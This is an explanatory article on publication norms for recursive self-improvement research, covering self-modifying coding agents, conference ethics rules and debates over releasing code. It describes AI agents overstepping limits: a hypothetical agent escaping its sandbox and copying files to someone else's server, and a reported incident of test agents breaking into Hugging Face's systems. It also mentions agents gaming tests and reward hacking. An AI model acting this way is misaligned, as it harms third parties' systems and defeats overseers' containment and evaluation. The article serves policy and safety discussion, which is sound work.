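# Publication norms for recursive self-improvement research in machine learning

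## What a self-improvement paper is and how it becomes public

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which in turn helps make a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Conitzer (2026) points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea then stayed theoretical for more than half a century. Machine learning researchers now publish papers in which agents rewrite their own code, models retrain themselves and automated systems carry out experiments. Publication norms are the rules and habits that determine what researchers disclose in such papers, who checks the work before it appears, and whether the code is released with it.

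People disagree about how much of the work an AI must do before the term RSI applies. Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press report in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that some leading companies count any feedback from an AI on how to improve a model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Conitzer ran into the same question in a working group that was trying to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI. The members had to ask whether RSI includes cases where humans still do some of the steps, which he thinks already describes the present, or where the AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve its own proposals.

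A publication rule based on the broad definition would cover any paper whose authors let a coding assistant help build a model, while one based on the narrow definition would cover almost nothing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) offers a more usable distinction between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external test that it cannot alter, and open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. The paper surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them study bounded self-refinement. Authors and reviewers mostly deal with self-improvement techniques, which are smaller in scope than either definition of RSI. A self-improvement technique is a published method by which an AI system changes its own code, weights, training data or research process.

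### Three kinds of technique

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps, engineers place it inside a harness, a normally fixed program that gives it tools, runs its code and enforces limits. A self-modifying agent can change part of its harness by rewriting the code for its own tools and way of working. The best-documented case is the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which was built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they used test scores instead.

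Other researchers leave the surrounding program alone and let the model change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a framework in which a model receives new information and writes a "self-edit" consisting of its own training examples and sometimes settings for the training run. Training on these examples permanently changes the weights. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself, including arbitrary code. In practice, the model in both papers produces only data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies.

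An automated AI scientist proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers with little human help. The AI Scientist, which Chen and colleagues count among the field's seminal works, was meant to do this. Such systems are self-improving only in a loose sense. Chen and colleagues observe that the gains compound across systems, since a method that one system discovers may end up in a quite different one.

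### One loop, step by step

All of these techniques run some version of the same loop, in which the system proposes a change, a test scores the result, and the surrounding program keeps or discards the change. Zhang and colleagues describe each step in detail.

The loop starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and suggests one feature that it lacks. It then receives that suggestion as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.

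The new agent then faces a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring. The paper uses SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix or extend existing code repositories, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. Full tests are expensive, so testing happens in stages. On SWE-bench, an agent first gets ten tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets fifty more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of those sixty and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 200.

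The outer program discards only agents that fail to compile or can no longer edit a codebase, so it keeps agents that score below their parents. This mattered on SWE-bench, where the path to an agent that beat all its predecessors included drops in score at the 4th and 56th iterations. Over 80 iterations, the SWE-bench score climbed from 20.0% to 50.0%. The Polyglot score more than doubled, starting at 14.2% and reaching 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

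The best evidence for calling the system "recursive" is a control run in which the original agent did all the rewriting and never benefited from its own improvements. Its gains tapered off quickly, so the improved agents do seem to have been better at improving agents. This inference assumes, as the paper openly states, that a better score on coding tasks means a better ability to modify oneself. The agent also could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The system is bounded under Chen and colleagues' definition, although the paper's subtitle uses "open-ended" to describe a search that keeps many branches alive.

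SEAL's loop has the same structure. The model writes self-edits, a program applies them, and the updated model's score is the reward used to train the model to write better ones. Testing is the weak step for an automated AI scientist, because no benchmark settles whether a research claim is sound. Chen and colleagues note that such systems produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

These loops all run code that no person wrote, so researchers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code can access and how many resources it can use. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access.

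They also took the best agent, which the loop had found using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model. This matters for publication because the improvement is in ordinary code, which anyone with a copy can run with models released after the work was done.

### From preprint to proceedings

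A paper often becomes public first as a preprint, a version that its authors post before peer review. They usually post it on arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long shared their work this way (CERN Courier, 2026). Volunteer moderators, all experts in their subjects, screen each submission for topic, form and scholarly interest, but they do not referee it. They can move a paper to another category or decline it. The grounds that arXiv lists for declining a paper concern scholarship and presentation. They do not include harm that others might do with a method, though the list is not exhaustive and arXiv reserves the right to refuse anything.

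arXiv has recently tightened its rules, but to address other problems. CERN Courier reports that authors who leave unchecked language model output in a paper now risk a year's suspension, and according to The Decoder, the computer science section takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. Once arXiv announces a paper, it stays on the permanent record. arXiv considers a request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work, so authors with doubts about releasing a method need to settle them before they post.

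Peer review happens elsewhere, mostly at conferences. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is the field's big December meeting. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, took place in Seoul this July. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, reviews papers in the open on the website OpenReview. TMLR, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, is a journal that accepts papers all year, and NeurIPS (2026) will also include 64 TMLR papers in its programme in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference. They usually don't publish proceedings, so authors can present a method there and still submit it to a main conference.

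All of these venues allow earlier preprints. ICML only forbids authors from advertising the work as an ICML submission during review, and NeurIPS (2026) tells its reviewers not to search for the public version. A technique may therefore be public well before review begins.

Submitting a paper can also make it public, depending on the venue. If authors withdraw a paper from ICLR after the submission deadline, it stays online under their names in a section for withdrawn papers. At TMLR, the action editor handling a paper can reject it immediately. Otherwise, the editor sends it to at least three reviewers. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the paper becomes public at that point and stays public even if it is rejected. NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected submission only if its authors ask.

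During peer review, the editors decide whether to stop a paper. At NeurIPS, reviewers score a submission, an area chair weighs the scores and proposes a decision, a senior area chair checks it, and the programme chairs make the final decision. The programme chairs can also reject a paper without review for breaking rules on format or anonymity. Reviewers assess papers on fairly narrow grounds. The programme chairs of ICLR name two, correctness and significance, and neither covers danger. Authors can respond to criticism everywhere, but ICLR lets them upload revisions until the public discussion closes, whereas NeurIPS accepts no new version until after acceptance. Reviewers may also run the code that authors submit. NeurIPS does not vet this code and recommends running it in a container, a virtual machine or a cloud computer cut off from the network, which is sensible for a self-modifying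 agent.

Ethics review is a separate, advisory round that starts when a reviewer or area chair flags a submission. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, comment on risks and harms, and recommend changes. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML cannot reject papers, but the programme chairs can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever the scientific quality. NeurIPS describes such rejections as rare and says that in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. It does not label flagged papers publicly, and the ethics review of an accepted paper becomes public only if the authors choose to release it.

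Under the NeurIPS handbook, an area chair can act without an ethics review if a paper does not discuss the dual-use implications of its method, meaning its potential for harmful as well as useful purposes. The chair decides whether to ask for a revision in the final version or reject the paper. At TMLR, the action editor takes ethical concerns to the editors-in-chief, who can withdraw a submission.

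After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare the final, or camera-ready, version. They can add a discussion of risks or remove a detail that reviewers thought unwise to print, but the removed detail may still be public. ICML now publishes the original submission, including supplementary material, beside the final version, and arXiv may already hold an earlier draft. Later sanctions don't erase much either. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status if it finds a breach of its code of ethics, while TMLR leaves a retracted paper on OpenReview, marked as retracted.

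Of the steps in making a paper public, authors have the most control over releasing code. NeurIPS strongly encourages code release for accepted papers, and asks authors whose models carry a high risk of misuse to release them with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. ICLR publishes any code that authors upload with the paper or link to in it. Once discussion opens, authors can instead post a link that only the reviewers and area chairs see. Zhang and colleagues released their code publicly on GitHub, and promised in their ethics statement to sandbox it by default and remove any component that grants elevated access to a system.

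### Four views

Researchers and institutions disagree about whether this path suits self-improvement techniques. The present rules rest on the view that general research ethics is enough, and that a paper on a self-modifying agent needs the same scrutiny as any other paper that might do harm. Others want authors to publish such methods in full, including code, so that everyone can test them and learn to defend against them. A third group also favors publication, but with a containment statement that describes how the authors isolated the system, what it could reach and what went wrong. The most restrictive view is that authors should release some methods in stages, with a check after the results are published and before the code or weights are, and should not publish others at all.

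## The view behind today's rules: general research ethics is enough

Conferences treat a paper on a self-modifying agent much like a paper on speech recognition. Reviewers judge the science, ethics reviewers advise when someone raises a concern, and one code of ethics applies to every topic. The organisers wrote most of these rules before self-improvement papers were common. ICLR last reviewed its Code of Ethics in August 2020, and NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) date the NeurIPS Code to April 2023. The case for leaving the rules alone therefore relies on the reasons venues give for their general approach, applied to a kind of paper the organisers probably did not have in mind.

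### The case for one set of rules

A rule for self-improvement papers would have to define which papers it covers, and researchers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. General ethics rules avoid this problem because they concern consequences. A reviewer has to ask whether a method could injure people, open a security hole or help someone commit fraud. The answer does not depend on whether a paper calls its system a self-improving agent or an optimiser, so authors gain nothing by changing the name.

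It is also hard to say how much any one paper adds to a harm. TMLR notes in its ethics guidelines that most papers present general-purpose methods, and that real-world impact often comes from the combined progress of many papers. Self-improvement techniques fit that description well. Zhang and colleagues built their agent from a commercial language model and tested it on benchmarks made by others, so a reviewer rating the danger of that paper would mostly be rating the existing model and benchmarks.

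Special rules could also discourage candour. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms. This openness matters more for a self-modifying agent than for most systems, because often only the authors know what it did in the sandbox. If the word "self-improving" triggered a special review or a delay, some authors would presumably write less about what their system can do. The venues offer no data on this prediction, but anyone who proposes a stricter regime has to address it.

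Defenders of the present rules can also point out that ethics already counts towards the decision. Ethics reviewers, who may be volunteers from other fields, only advise, but ordinary reviewers consider ethics when they score a paper. On the NeurIPS review form, "unaddressed ethical considerations" can justify the lowest overall score, and a paper can get either of the two highest scores only if it has none. So the people with the technical knowledge to understand a self-modifying agent can also mark down the paper describing it.

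### What the venues require

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has three main parts. The first deals with harms the research process can cause and covers human participants and data. The second lists eight areas of social impact: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. The third suggests ways to reduce harm, such as documentation, licences and a responsible release strategy.

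NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions, which is included in its paper template. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and justify each answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is not usually a reason to reject a paper, but the conference rejects papers without a checklist before review. It publishes the completed checklists of accepted papers. NeurIPS asked for a broader-impact statement in 2020 but does not now require a "broader impacts" section. Authors must still consider possible harms, and they can discuss them anywhere in the paper.

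The NeurIPS review form has a box for each of eight areas of concern, including safety and security, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to tick one only if the concern would justify rejection once confirmed. On the Evaluations and Datasets track, which takes papers on benchmarks, tools and data, the reviewer must also feel unable to judge the problem or suggest a remedy alone (NeurIPS, 2026). Otherwise, the reviewer should put the advice in the ordinary review. Once a reviewer ticks a box, an ethics reviewer mainly tests the concern that reviewer raised. Under the 2024 NeurIPS guidelines, ethics reviewers could add concerns of their own, and a paper did not need to resolve a risk completely.

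ICML has stricter formal requirements for authors but perhaps demands less substance. Every paper must include an impact statement on the likely social consequences of the work. Authors may copy a stock statement word for word if their paper raises only the familiar issues of advancing the field, though ICML warns them that this text will be visible if someone later flags the paper. ICML asks authors on its *Research Ethics* page to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, methodology, application or data. Risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" may fall outside the scope of the research, and authors need not address them fully.

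For its 2027 conference, ICLR recommends but does not require an ethics statement of up to one page, and tells authors that they can omit it if they know of no ethical issue with their work. Suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". All authors must read the ICLR Code and acknowledge it when they submit. Unlike the NeurIPS Code, it obliges researchers to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy it. This duty appears in a passage about data aggregation and the emergent properties of systems, and ICLR describes the whole Code as a set of principles that authors should not read as prescriptive.

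TMLR expects authors to discuss potential harms where they apply and to suggest ways of reducing them, "while avoiding excessive speculation". It also assesses the depth of that discussion. In an example from its guidelines that is close to the present subject, TMLR expects authors who present a new attack on machine learning systems to supply defences too, as computer security researchers normally do.

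These rules are worded similarly because ICML and TMLR both adapted theirs from NeurIPS. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language processing, has a checklist whose suggested remedies match the NeurIPS list almost word for word. An omission at NeurIPS therefore tends to recur at other venues, and a correction might spread the same way. ACL Rolling Review's own *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, however, define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Under that test, self-modifying agents will raise fewer concerns as more people build them, whether or not the risk changes.

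arXiv asks for none of this. Its moderators could turn away a dangerous paper under their general right to refuse, but authors have no published test of hazard to prepare for. This is an awkward fact for anyone who relies on ethics review, since a method may be on arXiv for months before a reviewer can flag it.

### A self-modifying agent on the NeurIPS checklist

Suppose a team submits a paper to NeurIPS on a coding agent much like the one Zhang and colleagues built, and releases the code on GitHub. Suppose also that during one run an agent escaped its sandbox through a fault in the sandboxing software and copied files to someone else's server. The team noticed, stopped the run and fixed the fault. The table applies the NeurIPS checklist to this imaginary paper.

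| Checklist item | Likely answer | What it means for this paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | Yes | "Self-improving" must match what the tests found. The team may mention larger goals if it is clear that it has not reached them. |
| 2. Limitations | Yes | The team should state strong assumptions, for instance that coding scores measure an agent's ability to modify itself. |
| 3. Theory and proofs | N/A | The paper has no theorems. |
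| 4. Reproducibility | Yes | The paper must make clear how to reproduce the algorithm, whether or not the code is available. |
| 5. Open data and code | Yes | The team supplies commands and the software environment. "No" would also be acceptable. |
| 6. Experimental details | Yes | The team reports settings and how it chose them. |
| 7. Error bars | Possibly no | Runs can take weeks, and NeurIPS itself gives excessive cost as an example of a proper reason. |
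| 8. Computing resources | Yes | The team reports hardware, memory and running time, and says whether failed experiments used more. |
| 9. Code of Ethics | Yes | The team declares that the research conforms "in every respect". |
| 10. Broader impacts | Yes or N/A | The answer depends on whether the agent counts as a generic method. |
| 11. Safeguards | N/A | The question concerns risky data and models, and the team releases neither. |
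| 12. Existing assets | Yes | The team names the model version and benchmarks and respects their licences and terms of use. |
| 13. New assets | Yes | The team documents the released code, including its licence and limitations. |
| 14–15. Human participants | N/A | Nobody took part as a research subject. |
| 16. Use of language models | Yes | The model is a core part of the method, so the team must describe its use. |

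Item 10 is the hardest to answer. NeurIPS asks authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application, but not remote ones. For example, a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help someone train a deepfake generator faster. The worst harms from a coding agent that gets better at coding also depend on what other people later do with it, but the agent runs machine-written commands on the computer of whoever downloads it. Any harm from those commands needs no further invention, so "yes" seems the better answer. The checklist instructions would still let the team argue for N/A, and a reviewer would probably not reject the paper for it. But the area chair could treat a missing discussion of dual use as a flaw and ask for a revision.

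Item 11 is the only question about safeguards for release, and it does not cover the agent's code. All the self-modification in this experiment happens in that code, which the team releases, while the model's weights stay fixed and belong to a company. Item 11 would apply if the team had used a method like SEAL and released retrained weights with a high risk of misuse. A careful team could put warnings about the code under item 13, since documentation of a new asset should include its limitations.

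Items 4 and 5 encourage openness, though unequally. Papers on new methods can omit code with little trouble, but a "no" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". For a closed model, NeurIPS accepts limited access, such as access for registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. It has no matching provision for an algorithm that the authors consider too dangerous to describe, although it invites authors with difficult cases to explain their own approach. The requirements are stricter in the Evaluations and Datasets track, where NeurIPS would require working code at submission if the team presented its system as a reusable evaluation toolkit.

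The Code of Ethics, which item 9 brings in, handles the released software better. Its security clause covers applications that might expose systems to attack or "cause serious accidents when deployed in real world environments". Researchers who see such a risk should take steps against it, or at least recommend some. The clause easily covers an agent that strangers will run on their own machines. Zhang and colleagues promise to sandbox their released code by default, which is the sort of step the clause describes, so the general rule gives a sensible result here without mentioning self-improvement.

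Other clauses apply in smaller ways. The environmental clause covers the energy that long runs use. The data rules require the team to respect the benchmarks' licences and to say how representative any new tasks are. NeurIPS also expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, so if the paper describes the fault in the sandboxing software, the team should tell the software's makers. The clauses on discrimination, surveillance and bias are barely relevant. Two of the suggested mitigation measures, access to research artefacts and reproducibility, encourage the team to share code, software versions and settings so that outsiders can examine them.

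### What the agent does while it runs

That leaves the copied files. Neither heading in the first part of the Code, on harms caused by the research process, covers them, though this is the obvious place for them. One heading protects people who take part in a study, through fair wages and ethical approval, and the other protects people whose data the researchers use. When models only produced text or labels, these were usually the ways a machine learning experiment could hurt someone. An agent that acts on other computers can also harm people who are neither participants nor sources of data.

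Several other clauses come close to covering this accident. The security clause mentions serious accidents, but only in applications and deployment, and this one happened in an experiment. The safety clause includes side effects, but it is about technology that people could use "to harm, injure or kill". A clause under human rights prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Unauthorised access to a server is a crime in many countries, so a strict reader might apply this clause to the whole paper. It would be strange to penalise a team for reporting an accident honestly, and it would discourage other teams from reporting theirs.

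The most useful text is the general sentence that opens the second part, in which NeurIPS says that authors should "transparently communicate the known or anticipated consequences of research". The copied files are a known consequence, so on a literal reading the team should already report them. But the sentence introduces a list about effects on society, and no checklist question covers it. Item 8 is more specific and requires the team to say whether failed runs used extra computing time, but no item requires them to say what those runs did.

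The main objection to the present rules is that they deal with what other people might do with a finished method and mostly pass over what the system does while its authors are running it. NeurIPS advises reviewers to isolate any submitted code that they run, but gives authors no such advice about the weeks of experiments before submission. NeurIPS and ICML also make allowances for general-purpose methods. They have good reasons for this, but the allowances favour papers whose methods could improve almost any agent. Ethics review starts with a flag, and reviewers can only flag what they can see. If a system escaped during experiments, the team could leave this out of its paper without breaking any specific disclosure rule.

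Defenders reply that the security clause fills the gap. The Code is a statement of principles, and sensible reviewers will not excuse an agent's escape just because nobody had "deployed" it. An agent with a live network connection is already in a real-world environment, whatever the authors call the project. The review form also has a safety and security box that does not mention deployment. Other conferences use broader wording. ICML's phrase "methods, methodology, application" covers how the authors ran their experiments, and its flag for legal compliance includes terms of use, which an agent can violate during a run. ICLR's duty to report signs of system risk would apply almost directly to the escape.

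Defenders of this view can also reply that publication rules need not be the only safeguard. NeurIPS reminds contributors that funders and research institutions have their own codes and review requirements. Laws on computer misuse and a university's network rules apply to the team even if it never writes a paper.

These replies work for the released code and for papers that already describe an incident. Reviewers who read about the copied files have ample grounds to flag the paper, and ethics reviewers have ample grounds to comment. The replies are much weaker on disclosure. Even the ICLR duty sends researchers to a procedure for raising concerns about breaches of the Code, and requires nothing in the paper itself. The appeal to institutions has a similar problem. The NeurIPS Code tells authors working with human participants to go through their institution's approval process, or to set up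 an informal equivalent if none exists. It has no such instruction for experiments with agents, so a team could satisfy the Code without anyone outside the project looking at the plan.

Someone who believes in general rules could accept all of this and still reject a special regime for self-improvement. They could write the missing clause without defining RSI, by requiring authors to report any effect that an experimental system had outside its test environment. The clause would apply equally to an agent that browses the web, a program that tests network security and a robot.

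### Changes since July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the field's shared code and models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in August. This is the kind of incident that might lead conferences to add a rule on containment. None of the main machine learning conferences appears to have done so yet, partly because of timing.

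The break-in took place on 11–13 July, during the main NeurIPS ethics review period of 6–20 July. Authors had submitted their papers long before, so a new requirement could at most have affected final versions. The Code in the 2026 handbook differs in places from the copy on the conference's website. In the handbook, NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate breaches even after publication and lists penalties for them. Neither version has a clause on what a system does during an experiment.

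ICLR had more opportunity to act, because its call for 2027 was open in the weeks after the attack. In early August, the call highlighted new policies on co-authorship, reviewing duties and the use of AI, but had nothing on how authors should isolate agents. The organisers were apparently still editing their pages, since the call gives a paper deadline of 25 September and the author guidelines of late July give 16 September. The older Code of Ethics still applies. ICLR said it would review the Code regularly, at first every year, but the last review is still dated August 2020.

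AAAI, a long-established general conference on artificial intelligence, closed the first phase of submissions for its 2027 meeting on 28 July. It limits each author to ten submissions across most of its technical programme. It is also continuing its trial of AI-assisted peer review, in which humans alone decide on papers, in line with its general code of professional ethics. These measures address the volume of papers and the integrity of review.

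ICML has dealt with new problems by adding examples to its ethics flags while keeping the flags themselves general. In 2024 it listed data protection law, copyright and terms of use as examples under legal compliance, and plagiarism and collusion under research integrity. By 2026 it had added the EU AI Act to the first flag and prompt injection, the planting of hidden instructions for AI reviewers, to the second. It could add uncontained agents in the same way, under the existing flag for responsible research practice. ICML last revised its 2026 call in December 2025, and a call for 2027 does not seem to be out.

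## The view that self-improvement methods should be published in full

NeurIPS already encourages authors to release code, and ICLR publishes any code they upload. Supporters of full publication think this default is right for self-improvement techniques, and that authors should release the method, the code and the records of their runs together. Much of their argument is about who could still study these techniques if authors stopped publishing them.

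### The case for openness

Companies make claims about self-improvement that outsiders cannot test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) notes that Anthropic cited Claude's rising success rate on "open-ended" coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement, with a language model judging which sessions had succeeded. Outsiders can't rerun those sessions, but anyone with enough computing power can compare a published self-improvement loop with a simpler method. One team did this for systems that evolve code and presented the result as a poster at an ICLR workshop this year. According to a summary in Stash's *RSI's failure modes are getting characterized*, plain random or sequential sampling did as well as the evolutionary systems on the same budget.

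Full publication also keeps universities involved. According to the newsletter Turing Post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the most interesting version of self-improvement loops is probably the one that leading companies are already working on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says that these companies use their newest models internally before release, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet public. If academics stopped publishing, the work would presumably continue inside these companies, where outsiders see least of it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which favours limits on some research, accepts that restricting access concentrates power and that broad access may speed up the discovery of countermeasures.

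Safety researchers need the methods too. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended search has its own safety problems, the main one being whether people can predictably control its creativity. That is hard to study without a working system. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune says the same algorithms can make AI safer. He cites Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates prompts that expose a model's weaknesses so that developers can fix them. He also considers self-improving AI "inevitable", so he wants talented people, especially those who worry about safety, to work on it.

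In this essay, Clune is defending research on self-improvement, not its publication. He recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to pursue such research. He promises safety work but does not say whether the company will publish its methods. Supporters of openness could take his move as a sign of how easily the research might shift from universities to companies.

Supporters of full publication also argue that it carries little risk because the measured gains are modest. Chen and colleagues found that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse elsewhere. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) states that it is unclear how such loops affect the efficiency of frontier research. The tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave preliminary evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended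 research on their own, though the researchers acknowledge that automating AI development may not require that skill.

Newer evidence from inside Anthropic complicates this argument. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses a METR study of the company. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing was growing even faster. The employee calls the pattern "weak recursion", in which AI is a major input to better AI while people still choose the goals. The employee sees almost no evidence of "strong recursion", in which AI plans and builds its own successor.

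The METR result comes from a company with enormous resources, so it doesn't show that a university's published loop is powerful. But it suggests that modest benchmark gains are a poor guide to what the same ideas can do with more computing power and better models. Conitzer argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes of RSI, which is a reason not to extrapolate confidently from small experiments in either direction.

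### The ICLR 2026 workshop

The ICLR 2026 Workshop on AI with Recursive Self-Improvement, held in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April, is an example of how the field shares this work when nobody restricts it. ICLR accepted 40 of 135 valid workshop proposals, as many as the venue had room for.

Its website lists nine organisers. Five work at companies: Ailing Zeng (Anuttacon), Deyao Zhu (ByteDance), Yunzhong He (Scale), Levi Li (Tencent) and Vikas Chandra (Meta). Jürgen Schmidhuber, who devised the Gödel machine, and Mingchen Zhuge are at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Yan Hu is at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Sherry Yang has posts at New York University and DeepMind. ICLR's programme also names Rong Zou. Tencent and Meta sponsored the event, so the split between open universities and closed companies is less clear than the argument for openness implies.

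The organisers sorted the subject into six lenses:

1. what changes in the system, such as its weights, memory, tools or architecture
2. when it changes: during a task, at test time or after deployment
3. how the change comes about, for example through rewards, imitation or evolutionary search
4. where the system operates, from websites and games to robots and laboratories
5. alignment, security and safety
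6. evaluation and benchmarks

The two examples given under safety were long-horizon stability and regression risk. Both concern whether a system keeps working as it changes, not what it might do to other people's computers. The abstract on ICLR's site lists only five lenses and omits safety, although it includes the question of how to "design, evaluate, and govern these loops".

The workshop accepted 110 papers, which ICLR's *Accepted Papers* page divides into 4 oral presentations, 21 spotlights, 75 posters and 10 short papers. According to ICLR's programme, one of the orals was a benchmark of whether agents can automate the later stages of training a language model. Judging by their titles, a few papers deal directly with safety, including "Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents" and one on safeguards for alignment during RSI. Most are about improving systems at coding, reasoning,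 robotics or other tasks.

Clune, whose group won an Outstanding Paper Award at the workshop, lists a 3% acceptance rate for oral presentations in his CV. If that is a share of all submissions, the workshop received between 115 and 160 papers and accepted most of them.

Review was single-blind, meaning that only the reviewers' identities were hidden. The workshop was non-archival, so it published no proceedings, but ICLR required every workshop to make its accepted papers public on OpenReview by 1 March, eight weeks before this one met.

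Authors had to disclose all sources of funding. The organisers banned AI-generated papers but allowed AI-generated demonstrations, systems and experiments if authors clearly disclosed them. Authors also had to follow ICLR's policy on language models and say how they had used the models. The organisers did not ask for a containment statement, so authors could describe a self-modifying agent without explaining how they had isolated it.

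### Hyperagents, an example of full release

Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, also led a follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), during an internship at Meta, with colleagues there and at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute, the University of Edinburgh and New York University. *Hyperagents* aims to remove a limit in the earlier system, where the agent diagnosed its failures and proposed changes by following a human-written prompt that it could not edit. This worked for coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting its own code. Getting better at judging papers does not have that effect.

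A hyperagent combines two parts in one Python program. The task agent does the assigned task, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The outer program runs much the same loop as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the parent's meta agent decides what to change. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier generations and the number of rounds left. Its initial one-line instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. If the outer program later picks the resulting child as a parent, the child's rewritten meta agent makes the next changes.

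Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let agents change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds, partly for safety and partly to stop agents from gaming the tests. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents, except in a side experiment that let agents rewrite it. The agents' rules scored 0.491 on average, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule, but the differences were not statistically significant.

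The table shows the main results on held-out tests, as medians of five runs on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Starting agent | Hyperagents | Meta agent frozen | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (full Polyglot benchmark) | 0.084 | 0.267 | – | 0.307 (Darwin Gödel Machine) |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.0 | 0.630 (an existing AI reviewer) |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.213 | 0.348 (the standard reward function) |

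On coding, the new system roughly matched its predecessor, although it started from a lower score. In paper review, the agent only had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, not write a useful review. Its starting score of 0.0 came from answers in the wrong format, so a better baseline is an early version that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time.

In the robot task, the agents wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns. They practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and then had to write one for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. They usually found one that made the robot jump.

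The team also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to the last two tasks. The adapted version scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, and the difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant. On this evidence, hyperagents can replace human tuning but have not clearly outperformed it.

The best evidence that the meta agent itself improved comes from a transfer test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper review and robot runs, froze their meta agents and had them build graders for Olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds these graders scored 0.630, while the original meta agent's graders scored 0.0. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. In a 200-round experiment with self-modification switched on, however, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and fresh ones 0.610. The difference was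 not significant, so the learned skill seems to be mainly a head start. The researchers say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

The project's code is on GitHub, along with the logs, prompts, data splits and agents. The language models could not be released because they were closed commercial products. Meta labels the project "open source", but the licence forbids commercial use, according to VentureBeat. The repository carries a warning, reproduced on the documentation site Mintlify, that model-written code "may still behave destructively due to limitations in model capability or alignment", and anyone who uses the repository accepts that risk.

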